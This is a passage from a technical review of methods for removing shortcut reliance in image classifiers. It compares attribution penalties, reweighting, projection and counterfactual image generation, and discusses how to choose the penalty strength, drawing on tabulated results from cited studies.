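| Reward for attribution on the digit | 96.6% | 21.9 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 53.8 |

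The input-gradient penalty removed the square from input-gradient heatmaps but not from those of Grad-CAM or LIME. Combining penalties lowered most of the scores further, though LIME's stayed near 30, and each extra penalty requires more computation. On a similar dataset of clothing images, using all three penalties lowered LIME's score to 25.6, but accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 89.4% for the input-gradient penalty alone.

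The remaining LIME scores are hard to interpret. The penalised network scored 98.8%, the same as a network trained without any squares, which suggests that it had stopped relying on the square. LIME may be detecting a dependence that the accuracy test does not reveal, or it may be wrongly highlighting the corners. The wrong-reason score of the network trained without squares would help to show which, but Friedrich and colleagues do not report it.

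In the last row, rewarding attribution on the digit raised accuracy by almost 18 points, even though the explanations did not improve. The Grad-CAM score got worse and the other explanation scores changed little. On the clothing images, the same method did not improve accuracy.

Whether heatmaps appear to improve can depend on the explanation method. Chen and colleagues counted how often the main attributed region overlapped the object. One of the older penalties they tested on a vision transformer raised this rate from 38% to 44% when measured with RISE, which hides random parts of the image, but lowered it from 49% to 41% when measured with their own region search. Their own penalty transferred better, raising the rate in five of six comparisons under methods it did not use in training, including from 37.9% to 48.9% for Grad-CAM on a ResNet.

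Some methods are also poor at revealing a shortcut. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. They then tested the heatmaps only on images whose prediction changed when they added the confounder, so they knew the network was using it.

Sun and colleagues measured how many of the confounder's pixels were among the 10% with the highest attribution. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient-based method, scored about the same whether or not the training data had contained the confounder. SHAP was the best of the methods that explain an ordinary network, but it detected the lines poorly and the tag very well. Attri-Net, a network designed to produce its own explanations, gave the most balanced results. Low confounder relevance in one kind of heatmap may therefore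 mean only that this kind of heatmap cannot show the shortcut.

### When the penalised direction goes out of date

A concept penalty can miss reliance on the confounder in a similar way, because it measures sensitivity along only one direction. RR-ClArC freezes the early layers so that the confounder cannot move to another direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tested what happens when all the layers can change.

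The experiments used DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, and 2,066 training images from a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. To find the background's direction, the researchers placed each of 64 birds on both land and water and averaged the difference in activations. The test set contained 256 other birds, each on both backgrounds. With only 128 images in each group, differences of a few points are uncertain.

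When every layer was trainable, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, while training with attribution penalties at the last layer reached 93% to 97.7%. These penalties included the squared gradient along the direction and the squared change in output when an image's background level is replaced with another image's. With the penalties at an intermediate layer, accuracy was 85.9% to 93.8%, still higher than with the erasure methods, which remove the background from the activations instead of discouraging the network from using it.

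Erasure also made the background look more thoroughly removed than it was. After LEACE was applied at the intermediate layer, a newly trained linear detector barely detected the background there, with an AUC of 0.59. But a nonlinear detector still had an AUC above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again within two layers. The information had moved from the average activations into how the activations varied together, which a linear detector could not pick up but later layers could recover. With the attribution penalties at the same layer, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly, although the predictions depended on it much less.

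When the researchers calculated the direction only once, the network gradually began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover.

Recalculating the direction during training reduced this problem. With an update every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an update only every 5,000 steps, attribution to the background dropped after each update and then grew back before the next. The right interval depends on how quickly the network changes, which is affected by the learning rate. Testing confounder relevance after training also requires a newly calculated direction, since the old one can give a low score even when the network still uses the shortcut.

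### Where attribution penalties do change behaviour

The Waterbirds and Decoy MNIST results and RR-ClArC's large gains in shifted accuracy are strong evidence that penalising attributions can change what a network relies on. In all of these experiments, the penalty targeted the confounder itself, through an exact mask or a direction calculated from examples. Invariance and Alignment act on everything outside the object, which may be one reason they affected behaviour less, although the networks and datasets also differed.

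Sztukiewicz and colleagues found that explanations and behaviour improved together on CelebA. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise smiling on photographs selected so that neckties were correlated with the label, and tested it on data without this correlation. RR-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced the relevance of the necktie area and narrowed the gap in error rates between people with and without neckties, but lost some accuracy. Two methods that train directly for equal error rates also tended to move relevance away from the necktie. Adjusting only the classification threshold did not change the heatmaps, because it does not alter the network's scores.

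Chen and colleagues' attribution penalty did slightly better on average than training on altered images, but that comparison used ordinary photographs, where the background can still help. The advantage of sufficiency appeared when the shortcut stopped working.

Attribution penalties are better justified when the target explanation comes from knowledge of what causes the label. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a network to find the tips of cracks in aluminium from measurements of how the metal's surface had moved. They calculated the target heatmap from the Williams series, a formula for the stress field around a crack tip, instead of asking a person to outline the relevant area. The target therefore reflects the physical process that produces the measurements. Dembinsky and colleagues cite this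 work as a case where attribution constraints can help, and limit their own warning to targets that merely look plausible to a person.

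## Do penalties cost less accuracy than projection, reweighting or new data?

Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five debiasing methods on the same biased networks. RR-ClArC, which puts a penalty on a concept direction, raised average group accuracy more than projection or reweighting did, but less than adding newly generated images did. The paper does not report clean accuracy, but its figures imply that the penalty sometimes lowered accuracy on the groups that make up almost all of the training data.

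### The experiment

Delzer and Bender used five datasets that appeared earlier: Squares, CelebA smiling (confounded by watermark opacity), CelebA hair colour (by gender), Camelyon17 (by hospital tint) and Follicles (by size).

Each of the first four datasets was sampled to make two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the confounder matches the label in 98% of the images of both classes, which leaves two small groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and only the other is skewed, so there is one small group of the same size. The follicle images were used unchanged, which makes nine versions in all.

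For each version, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and started every correction method from that network. All but one of the methods require labels showing which images contain the confounder. The researchers ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels they got by grouping similar heatmaps.

### How the rivals work

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned the useful features but that its last layer gives the confounder too much weight. DFR therefore retrains only that layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group.

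GroupDRO updates all the layers. During training, it gives more weight to groups with high loss. It needs strong weight decay, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few images in a small group. Researchers normally train with GroupDRO from the start, but Delzer and Bender applied it to the already biased networks.

P-ClArC projects the confounder's direction out of the activations. In this experiment, the researchers also fine-tuned the layers after the projection.

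Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds new training images in four steps:

1. An image generator, trained on the same biased data, changes each image just enough to flip the network's prediction.
2. A teacher compares the two images and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the new image keeps the original label and joins the training set.
4. The network trains again on the enlarged set.

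For example, if a network relies on the watermark, the generator can change its prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" by fading the watermark and leaving the mouth alone. The teacher labels the new image "smiling", which adds to the small group of smiling people with faint watermarks. Delzer and Bender generated four images from each original and retrained only the last layer, using another network they had trained on balanced data as the teacher.

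### Results with the true confounder labels

Each cell gives average group accuracy, followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
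| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
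| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Across the nine versions, CFKD raised average group accuracy by a mean of 19.4 points, RR-ClArC by 14.3, P-ClArC by 10.6, GroupDRO by 6.6 and DFR by 4.2. RR-ClArC beat both P-ClArC and GroupDRO on eight of the nine, though some of the margins were tiny. It beat CFKD on only two, asymmetric Squares and symmetric Camelyon17.

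The worst-group results are closer. RR-ClArC and CFKD each scored higher in four of the nine comparisons and tied on the follicles, and their means were 60.5% and 63.4%, respectively.

RR-ClArC's average group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 was slightly lower than the uncorrected network's, while DFR, GroupDRO and P-ClArC each gained about 6 points. RR-ClArC gained only about 2 points on hair colour, where gender is hard to capture in a single direction.

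DFR's poor results are partly due to the experimental setup. Its inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had so little data that they reused training images, 8 from each group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On the follicles, DFR had 93 images per group, of which the network had classified only 81.6% correctly before the correction, and DFR gained 10 points.

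### What happened to the larger groups

The asymmetric versions can be used to estimate how much each correction reduces accuracy, because three of the four groups are large and together make up 99% of the training data. Accuracy on those three groups is therefore a rough guide to in-distribution accuracy.

On hair colour, for instance, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy is 78.6%, so its four group accuracies add up to 314.4. Subtracting the worst group's 66.1 leaves 248.3, an average of 82.8% for the other three. If the small group was not the worst, the three large groups averaged less than that, so the table's figures for corrected networks are upper limits. The figures for uncorrected networks are based on the assumption that the small group was the worst, as the training proportions suggest.

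| Dataset (asymmetric) | Uncorrected | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 86.8% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 92.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| Smiling | 78.9% | 77.1% | 71.1% | 82.7% | 85.5% | 87.3% |
| Hair colour | 88.1% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 82.8% | 93.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 86.5% | 88.9% | 82.8% | 86.9% | 81.8% | 88.5% |

RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on the large groups by at least 5.3 points on hair colour and 4.7 points on Camelyon17. GroupDRO lowered it on every dataset except hair colour, by at least 3.6 to 7.8 points depending on the dataset. On Squares, RR-ClArC raised it, and this holds even if the small group was not the worst. The penalty therefore did not reduce large-group accuracy when the confounder was simple, but otherwise reduced it about as much as GroupDRO did.

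Plots of the networks' decisions on Squares are consistent with these estimates. GroupDRO corrected the predictions for many images in the small groups but made new mistakes in the large ones. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC corrected predictions in the small groups without reducing accuracy in the others.

According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), known corrections often lower overall performance for only modest reductions in shortcut reliance, and their effect varies greatly with the dataset and the type of shortcut.

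### Imperfect confounder labels

Grouping heatmaps gave usable confounder labels for only five of the nine versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender mostly outlined clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. The method sometimes found the wrong feature. In Camelyon17 it picked out a black bar covering part of some images, and in the hair-colour photographs it grouped people by background colour.

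The table shows average group accuracy with true labels and with heatmap labels. CFKD doesn't use these labels, so its results are the same in both cases.

| Dataset | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
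| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

RR-ClArC's mean over the five fell from 79.1% to 75.8%, still slightly above P-ClArC's 74.3%. But its results became erratic, with losses of more than 11 points on smiling and 11 on the follicles, where it ended below the uncorrected network. P-ClArC improved on the uncorrected network every time.

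Label errors do not explain all of this. The heatmap labels for Squares were almost perfect, but RR-ClArC's result there still changed by 7 points. On smiling, only 6 of the 30 images that the clustering placed in one small group belonged there. Yet one RR-ClArC network trained with those labels did about as well as the best one trained with true labels. The validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers did not select that network.

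### How much the new images add

CFKD's lead calls for some caution. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method and reported many of the same numbers as the 2026 comparison. Both people who wrote the comparison also worked on the 2025 paper, so neither paper independently confirms the other.

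The two papers also report different accuracies for DFR on symmetric Camelyon17, though their uncorrected accuracy is the same (55.3%). DFR reaches 63.2% in the 2026 comparison and 71.9% in the 2025 paper, so RR-ClArC's lead over it is 18 points by the first figure and 9 by the second.

Bender and colleagues argue that the comparison disadvantaged CFKD because the other methods received perfect group labels. But CFKD had a teacher trained on unbiased data, which the other methods lacked. In practice, the teacher would be a person, who would have to make 4,000 judgements for 1,000 images with four variants each.

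On Squares with a weaker shortcut, a human teacher also improved the network, as did a program that checked whether the changes fell inside a mask of the relevant region, but neither matched the teacher network. With a teacher that answered at random, the student's accuracy fell to chance. The teacher's knowledge accounts for most of CFKD's gain. Adding images from the same generator without a teacher raised average group accuracy on Squares by 3.8 points, compared with 43.4 with CFKD, and had no effect on Camelyon17.

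CFKD also improved networks whose training data had no link between the confounder and the label. Bender and colleagues think it corrected for other, unknown confounders. RR-ClArC achieved a similar improvement on these networks after an extensive search for good settings. A higher score after either correction therefore doesn't measure only how much of the shortcut it removed.

Accuracy depends heavily on the image generator. The one Delzer and Bender recommend raised Camelyon17 accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%. Of three alternatives, one left accuracy unchanged and the others lowered it to 50.8% and 48.4%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, even the recommended generator lowered worst-group accuracy, from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, because the generated tissue images looked plausible to them and they lacked the expertise to judge further.

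CFKD's gains were also much smaller for a network that started with better features. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised average group accuracy by 23.4 points for the ResNet-18. For UNI, a large model already trained on tissue images, the gain was 4.6 points when the model stayed frozen and 2.7 points when it was fine-tuned.

### Separating the confounder from the useful features

Another family of methods splits the network's internal representation into two parts. Müller and Berens (2026) tested several of these methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, using one part to predict the disease and the other to predict the confounder. The loss includes λ times a measure of how strongly the two parts depend on each other, which penalizes the representation rather than an explanation.

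One of their datasets consists of retinal scans, some of which show drusen (small deposits under the retina). To create a confounder, the researchers filtered a narrow band of fine detail out of some scans, so that the filtering matched the label in 95% of the training images. The original test scans are unfiltered, which allows a test of clean performance. The table gives the AUC and the training time.

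| Method | Clean scans | Filter unrelated to disease | Link reversed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 11 |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 10 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 76 |

Rebalancing repeats images from the small groups until all four groups are equally common. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence. None of these corrections lowered the clean AUC by more than 0.01, although the confounder affects the whole image. That compares well with RR-ClArC, which lost an average of 3.6 points of clean accuracy when it corrected for a hidden message in skin photographs. The comparison is loose because the retinal task is easy and AUC depends only on how the network ranks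 the scans. If a correction raised every score by the same amount, accuracy could fall while the AUC stayed at 0.99.

On chest X-rays, where the confounder was the patient's sex, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. When the link with sex was reversed, rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.46 to 0.84, and adding the distance correlation penalty raised it to 0.85. Müller and Berens drew these images from a collection of about 100,000, so repeating the rarer ones still gave the network a varied set, unlike DFR's 8 examples per group.

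However, rebalancing can leave the confounder in the representation. On the retinal scans, a simple classifier could still detect the filter from the disease part of the representation 80% of the time after rebalancing alone, but only 55% of the time with the added penalty. *BiasFlow* (2026) similarly argues that when a method reweights groups, high worst-group accuracy does not show that the earlier layers do not encode the spurious feature. DFR leaves those layers unchanged by design.

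### Correcting a network without retraining

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) correct a frozen network without knowing what the confounder is (*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*). For each class, they split the activations of image patches into a small set of recurring patterns, or concepts. They then shift the activations of misclassified images in the direction that reduces the error.

This shift tends to add "water" when the network has missed a waterbird on land, and to remove it when the network has mistaken a landbird on water for a waterbird. A concept that consistently behaves this way is probably a shortcut, since a missed waterbird already has the features of a waterbird. When the network is in use, the program subtracts the suspect concepts from the activations and rescales the result to the activations' original length.

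The table gives the results before and after suppression. As a check, the researchers also suppressed the same number of concepts at random.

| Network | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst group, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.1% → 86.4% | 45.9% → 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA hair colour | 95.3% → 94.9% | 43.4% → 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits, biased | 76.7% → 76.4% | 31.2% → 23.0% | 11.1% |
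| Coloured digits, unbiased | 95.8% → 94.8% | 88.3% → 82.4% | 79.3% |

The CelebA test set keeps most of the natural imbalance, so the 0.4-point drop there approximates the loss of in-distribution accuracy. The drop is small, but the gain is also modest. In the Waterbirds test set, bird type is no longer linked to background, so overall accuracy can rise.

In the biased digit network, suppressing the colour direction lowered accuracy in the worst group, probably because that direction overlapped with the digit's shape. In the unbiased network, which had no shortcut to remove, suppression lowered accuracy by 1 point overall and by 6 points in the worst group.

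### Which method suits which case

For a localised artefact such as a timestamp or watermark, a penalty is a good first choice, particularly if it can target only the affected class. The RR-ClArC penalty lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the ImageNet timestamp. Manipulating the activations directly can also preserve most of the clean accuracy. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a correction along a learned direction raised a chess-piece classifier's accuracy on watermarked images by 31 points, to 65%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1 point, to 92%. CFKD beat RR-ClArC by 6 to 11 points of average group accuracy on the celebrity watermarks, but it needs a good image generator and a reliable teacher.

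Diffuse confounders have no such default method. RR-ClArC was the best method on one version of Camelyon17's colour tint and the worst on the other. When thousands of images are available, the evidence better supports combining rebalancing with a dependence penalty, including on clean images. When gender was the confounder, CFKD was the only method that raised average group accuracy by more than 3 points.

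When the spurious correlation fails in only a few images, CFKD performs best in the 2026 comparison, followed by RR-ClArC. CFKD also works when there are no such images, because it creates them. RR-ClArC needs at least one class that has images both with and without the confounder, and DFR and GroupDRO need images from every group. When there are many labelled images from the small groups, the simpler DFR and GroupDRO are hard to outperform. The original DFR work, as quoted by Vitry and colleagues, reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 92.9% for DFR and 91.4% for GroupDRO, and on CelebA of 88.3% and 88.9%.

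If retraining is impossible, the options are projection and concept suppression, and knowing the confounder helps. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) removes known spurious concepts from a network built around readable concepts. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was comparable to GroupDRO's, but GroupDRO did better on CelebA. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits CLIP, a model that links images and text, by deleting the weight components that respond to backgrounds. This raised both overall and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

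## How should the penalty strength be chosen?

Developers usually choose a setting such as λ by training with several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. This fails when the validation images come from the same source as the training images, because the confounder then predicts the label in both. A network that stops using the confounder classifies fewer validation images correctly, so λ = 0 tends to score highest.

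In the first linear example, the in-distribution error is lowest at λ = 0, and more validation data from the same distribution would only make that choice more certain. If the useful features fit the labels as well as the confounder does, as on Waterbirds-100, the validation curve is nearly flat and the chosen λ depends on noise.

Including the penalty in the validation score does not help. The penalty is never negative, so raising λ never reduces the lowest achievable total loss, and comparing totals again favours λ = 0. Dembinsky and colleagues instead use the total validation loss to choose which epoch's network to keep within a single training run, which is fair because λ is the same for every epoch.

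### Matching the sizes of the two loss terms

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, recommends raising λ until the weighted explanation penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. This rule does not use validation accuracy. An untrained network with ten classes has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, so if its unweighted penalty is 0.0023, the rule gives a λ of 1,000.

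The rule comes from a sweep over λ. Test accuracy was highest when the cross-entropy and penalty terms had similar sizes at the start of training, and a difference of one order of magnitude had little effect. When λ was far too large, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than random guessing. In another of Ross's experiments, on Decoy MNIST, results became erratic when the penalty term was a few orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy.

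The rule fixes the ratio of the terms, so the λ it gives depends on the units of the penalty. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) follows the rule and uses a λ of 0.001 for a gradient penalty, a million times smaller than the value Ross and colleagues usually used. It reports that tuning led to the same choice. On VGG-16, the best λ that Dreyer and colleagues found for the input-gradient penalty ranged from 0.05 on the X-rays to 500,000 on CelebA. A developer can therefore reuse the ratio from another project, but not λ itself.

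Matching the terms requires only the masks or concept direction that the penalty already uses, but it does not measure whether the network still relies on the confounder. In the linear example, the unpenalised model has a squared error of 0.167 and a squared shortcut weight of 0.444, so the two terms match at λ = 0.375. The shifted error there is 0.85, compared with 1.28 without a penalty and 0.50 at best. Changing λ by an order of magnitude can matter a great deal, since a value ten times smaller gives a shifted error of 1.21 and one ten times larger gives 0.52.

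The resulting λ also depends on when the developer measures the terms. A ten-class network with random weights has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, but one that has already learned the training data might have a cross-entropy of 0.02. With the same unweighted penalty, the rule would give the trained network a λ over 100 times smaller. This matters for methods such as RR-ClArC, which start from a trained network.

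Dembinsky and colleagues used the rule to check whether their λ range was sensible. In some cases, even their strongest Invariance penalty fell outside the one order of magnitude that Ross found acceptable.

Choosing λ is harder with several penalties. To combine four losses, Dembinsky and colleagues reused the λ they had selected for each loss separately. With five values per loss, this means testing 20 settings instead of the 625 in a full grid. But a value that works well alone may be too strong alongside three other penalties, which may be one reason the combination often lowered in-distribution accuracy.

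### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights automatically. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trains a model both to classify prompts and to label the words that explain the classification. It balances the two losses with uncertainty weighting, a method from Kendall and colleagues (2018) that learns the weights along with the rest of the model. In a simple form, for a task loss T and an explanation loss P, the total is:

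loss = T/(2a) + P/(2b) + ½ log a + ½ log b

For given T and P, the best settings are a = T and b = P. Each weighted term then equals ½, and the effective λ is T/P, the value Ross's rule would give if the developer reapplied it at every step.

This can fail with a penalty on attributions. If P approaches zero, its weight grows without limit and ½ log b falls towards minus infinity, so a network could make this loss arbitrarily low by giving the same output for every image. The guardrail's explanation loss is safer here because a constant output would label many words wrongly. For an attribution penalty, the developer would need to set a lower limit on b.

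Another approach is to set a target for the penalty and let λ vary. After each step, the program could update λ as follows:

new λ = old λ + step size × (P − target), with a minimum of 0

The penalty weight rises while the penalty is above the target and falls while it is below. The developer still has to choose the target, but "at most 5% of the attribution on the patch" is easier to interpret than "λ = 10⁸". The target limits only the explanation, though, so the network's predictions may still depend on the patch.

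*Machine Learning from Explanations* removes λ in a different way, by giving the explanation loss its own optimiser and learning rate. Both optimisers are Adam, which rescales its steps so that multiplying a loss by a constant has almost no effect. The learning rates therefore set the penalty strength instead of λ, and they need tuning too. *Machine Learning from Explanations* tried three values for each rate and used an explanation-loss rate ten times higher for data with a spurious correlation than for data without one.

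*CÆNL* (2026), a paper on active learning, points out that a comparison with unpenalised training can't show whether adaptive weighting is useful, because the improvement might come from the added loss and a constant weight might have done as well. An adaptive explanation penalty therefore needs to beat the best fixed λ.

### Choosing by group accuracy

If the validation images have confounder labels, the developer can measure accuracy in each group and choose λ by a score that gives the small groups enough weight. The strictest common choice is worst-group accuracy, which protects the group with the lowest accuracy but does not reflect changes in the others.

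Medina and colleagues instead use the mean of worst-group and average accuracy, which they also use to decide when to stop training. They ran a preliminary grid search to set the range of λ, then 20 random trials for each method.

The choice of score can change which network ranks higher. On the Waterbirds test set, the absolute-difference version scored 87.5% in the worst group and 89.6% on average, while a version based on soft Dice, another overlap measure, scored 86.9% and 92.1%. The absolute-difference version is therefore 0.6 points better on worst-group accuracy, but the soft Dice version is 1 point better on the combined score.

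*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026) chooses settings by the harmonic mean of two AUCs. It studies networks that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and use chest drains as a shortcut. It measures one AUC on patients who fit the shortcut (sick with a drain, healthy without) and the other on patients who don't (sick without a drain, healthy with one). The optimisation program Optuna runs 50 trials per method to search for the highest harmonic mean, using earlier results to choose the next settings.

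A hypothetical example with three penalty strengths shows how the scores differ.

| Penalty | AUC, shortcut works | AUC, shortcut fails | Plain mean | Harmonic mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.775** | 0.735 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.750 | **0.747** | 0.70 |
| Strong | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.715 | 0.715 | **0.71** |

The plain mean favours the weak penalty, because a large gain where the shortcut works makes up for poor results where it fails. The worst AUC favours the strong penalty, which lowers AUC by 0.08 in one group and raises it by 0.01 in the other. The harmonic mean falls between them, counting both groups but giving more weight to improvements in the lower score.

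The plain and harmonic means differ greatly for a network that relies heavily on the shortcut. The paper's uncorrected network had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.226, which give a plain mean of 0.61 but a harmonic mean of 0.37. Adjusting the network's output probabilities separately for patients with and without drains brought both AUCs to 0.73. This adjustment has no penalty weight to choose, but it requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

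About a quarter of the 577 validation images in the main experiment break the shortcut, which is enough for a reasonably stable choice of settings. The test set is much smaller, with 25 images in each of the four groups. At an AUC of 0.73, that gives a standard error of about 0.07, so small differences between methods on this test could easily be due to chance.

### When a group has only two images

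All of these scores become unreliable when a group is very small. In Delzer and Bender's artificially confounded datasets, each small group has two validation images, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of images. The table lists the standard error for a true accuracy of 80%.

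| Images in the group | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points |
| 10 | 13 points |
| 25 | 8 points |
| 100 | 4 points |
| 400 | 2 points |

Suppose the network trained with one λ has a true accuracy of 80% in the small group, and the network trained with another has 60%. If their errors are independent, the better network scores higher on two images only 46% of the time. The two tie 39% of the time, and the worse network scores higher 15% of the time. With 100 images, the better network almost always scores higher.

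Trying more values of λ makes a misleading result more likely. A network with a true accuracy of 30% has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly. Among 22 such networks with independent errors, the chance that at least one scores 100% is 87%. The real chance would be lower because networks trained with similar values of λ tend to make the same mistakes, but a long search can still select a network that scored well by luck.

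Small groups also explain why Delzer and Bender's uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17 had an average group accuracy about 20 points higher on the validation set than on the test set. Two groups had only two validation images each, and the network misclassified both images in one group but happened to classify both correctly in the other.

In that validation set, one image from a small group changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points, while one from a large group changes it by about 0.26. Delzer and Bender call this kind of model selection inherently unreliable and consider it the likely reason some methods did better with imperfect confounder labels than with true ones. They also tried selecting by average group loss, which can take any value instead of only a few, but the loss still came from the same two images and the change made no substantial difference.

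Cross-validation would help a little. It trains several networks, holding out a different part of the data each time, so that every image serves once for validation. Each small group has ten images in the training and validation sets together, and using all ten for validation would reduce the standard error from 28 to 13 points.

If a program can insert the artefact, such as a timestamp, the developer can do much better by adding it to ordinary validation images from every class. Natural confounders such as gender or follicle size usually require new data. About 100 images in each small group is a reasonable minimum because the standard error of the accuracy is then 4 points, but this is still too large to distinguish values of λ whose accuracies differ by 2 or 3 points.

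### Choosing by explanation scores

Without group labels, a developer might choose the λ that gives the lowest confounder relevance. This needs a mask or a concept direction but no images that break the shortcut. However, the relevance score may improve without the predictions improving.

In Dreyer and colleagues' timestamp experiment on VGG-16, the input-gradient penalty reduced the timestamp's share of the attribution from 19.6% to 6.8%, while RR-ClArC reduced it to 8.7%. An explanation score would therefore rank the input-gradient penalty higher, but shifted accuracy was higher with RR-ClArC, at 62.6% compared with 49.6%.

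A low attribution score for the spurious feature can even come from a damaged network. When Dreyer and colleagues used P-ClArC to remove the collar direction from VGG-16's activations on CelebA, the collar's share of the attribution fell from 13.6% to 4.3%, but clean accuracy also fell from 93.7% to 56.6%. Choosing the penalty strength by an explanation score therefore also requires a minimum accuracy, and relevance should preferably be measured with a method that the penalty did not use.

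CFKD generates altered versions of images, changing each one until the network changes its prediction. It has no group labels to guide the number of training epochs, so Delzer and Bender chose that number using a different explanation score, feedback accuracy. This is the share of altered images for which a teacher agrees that the true class has changed. If the network relies on a watermark, many alterations change only the watermark, so the teacher disagrees and the score is low.

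Feedback accuracy tests what changes the network's prediction, so it measures behaviour more directly than a heatmap score does. It could also help choose λ for a penalty, using CFKD's image generator and teacher, but it did not prevent CFKD from lowering worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17.

### Weights from estimated causal effects

A single λ treats everything under the mask as equally spurious. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, instead set the strength for each attribute from an estimate of how much changing it would change the label. Their loss is:

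loss = task loss + R × Σ (change in output − estimated effect)²

The change in output is the difference in the network's prediction when a program changes only one attribute. Spurious attributes have no effect on the label, so correct estimates of each attribute's effect would push the network to ignore them while letting attributes that matter keep their influence.

The theory uses a simpler linear version in which each feature's penalty is weighted by 1 divided by the size of its estimated effect. If the estimates are 0.5 for a useful feature and 0.1 for a spurious one, the weights are 2 and 10. With one feature of each kind and a large enough R, the best classifier provably ignores the spurious feature if its estimated effect is smaller than the useful feature's. The estimates can therefore be inaccurate as long as their order is right. However, the proof assumes that the network represents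 the two features separately, so it doesn't cover entangled features.

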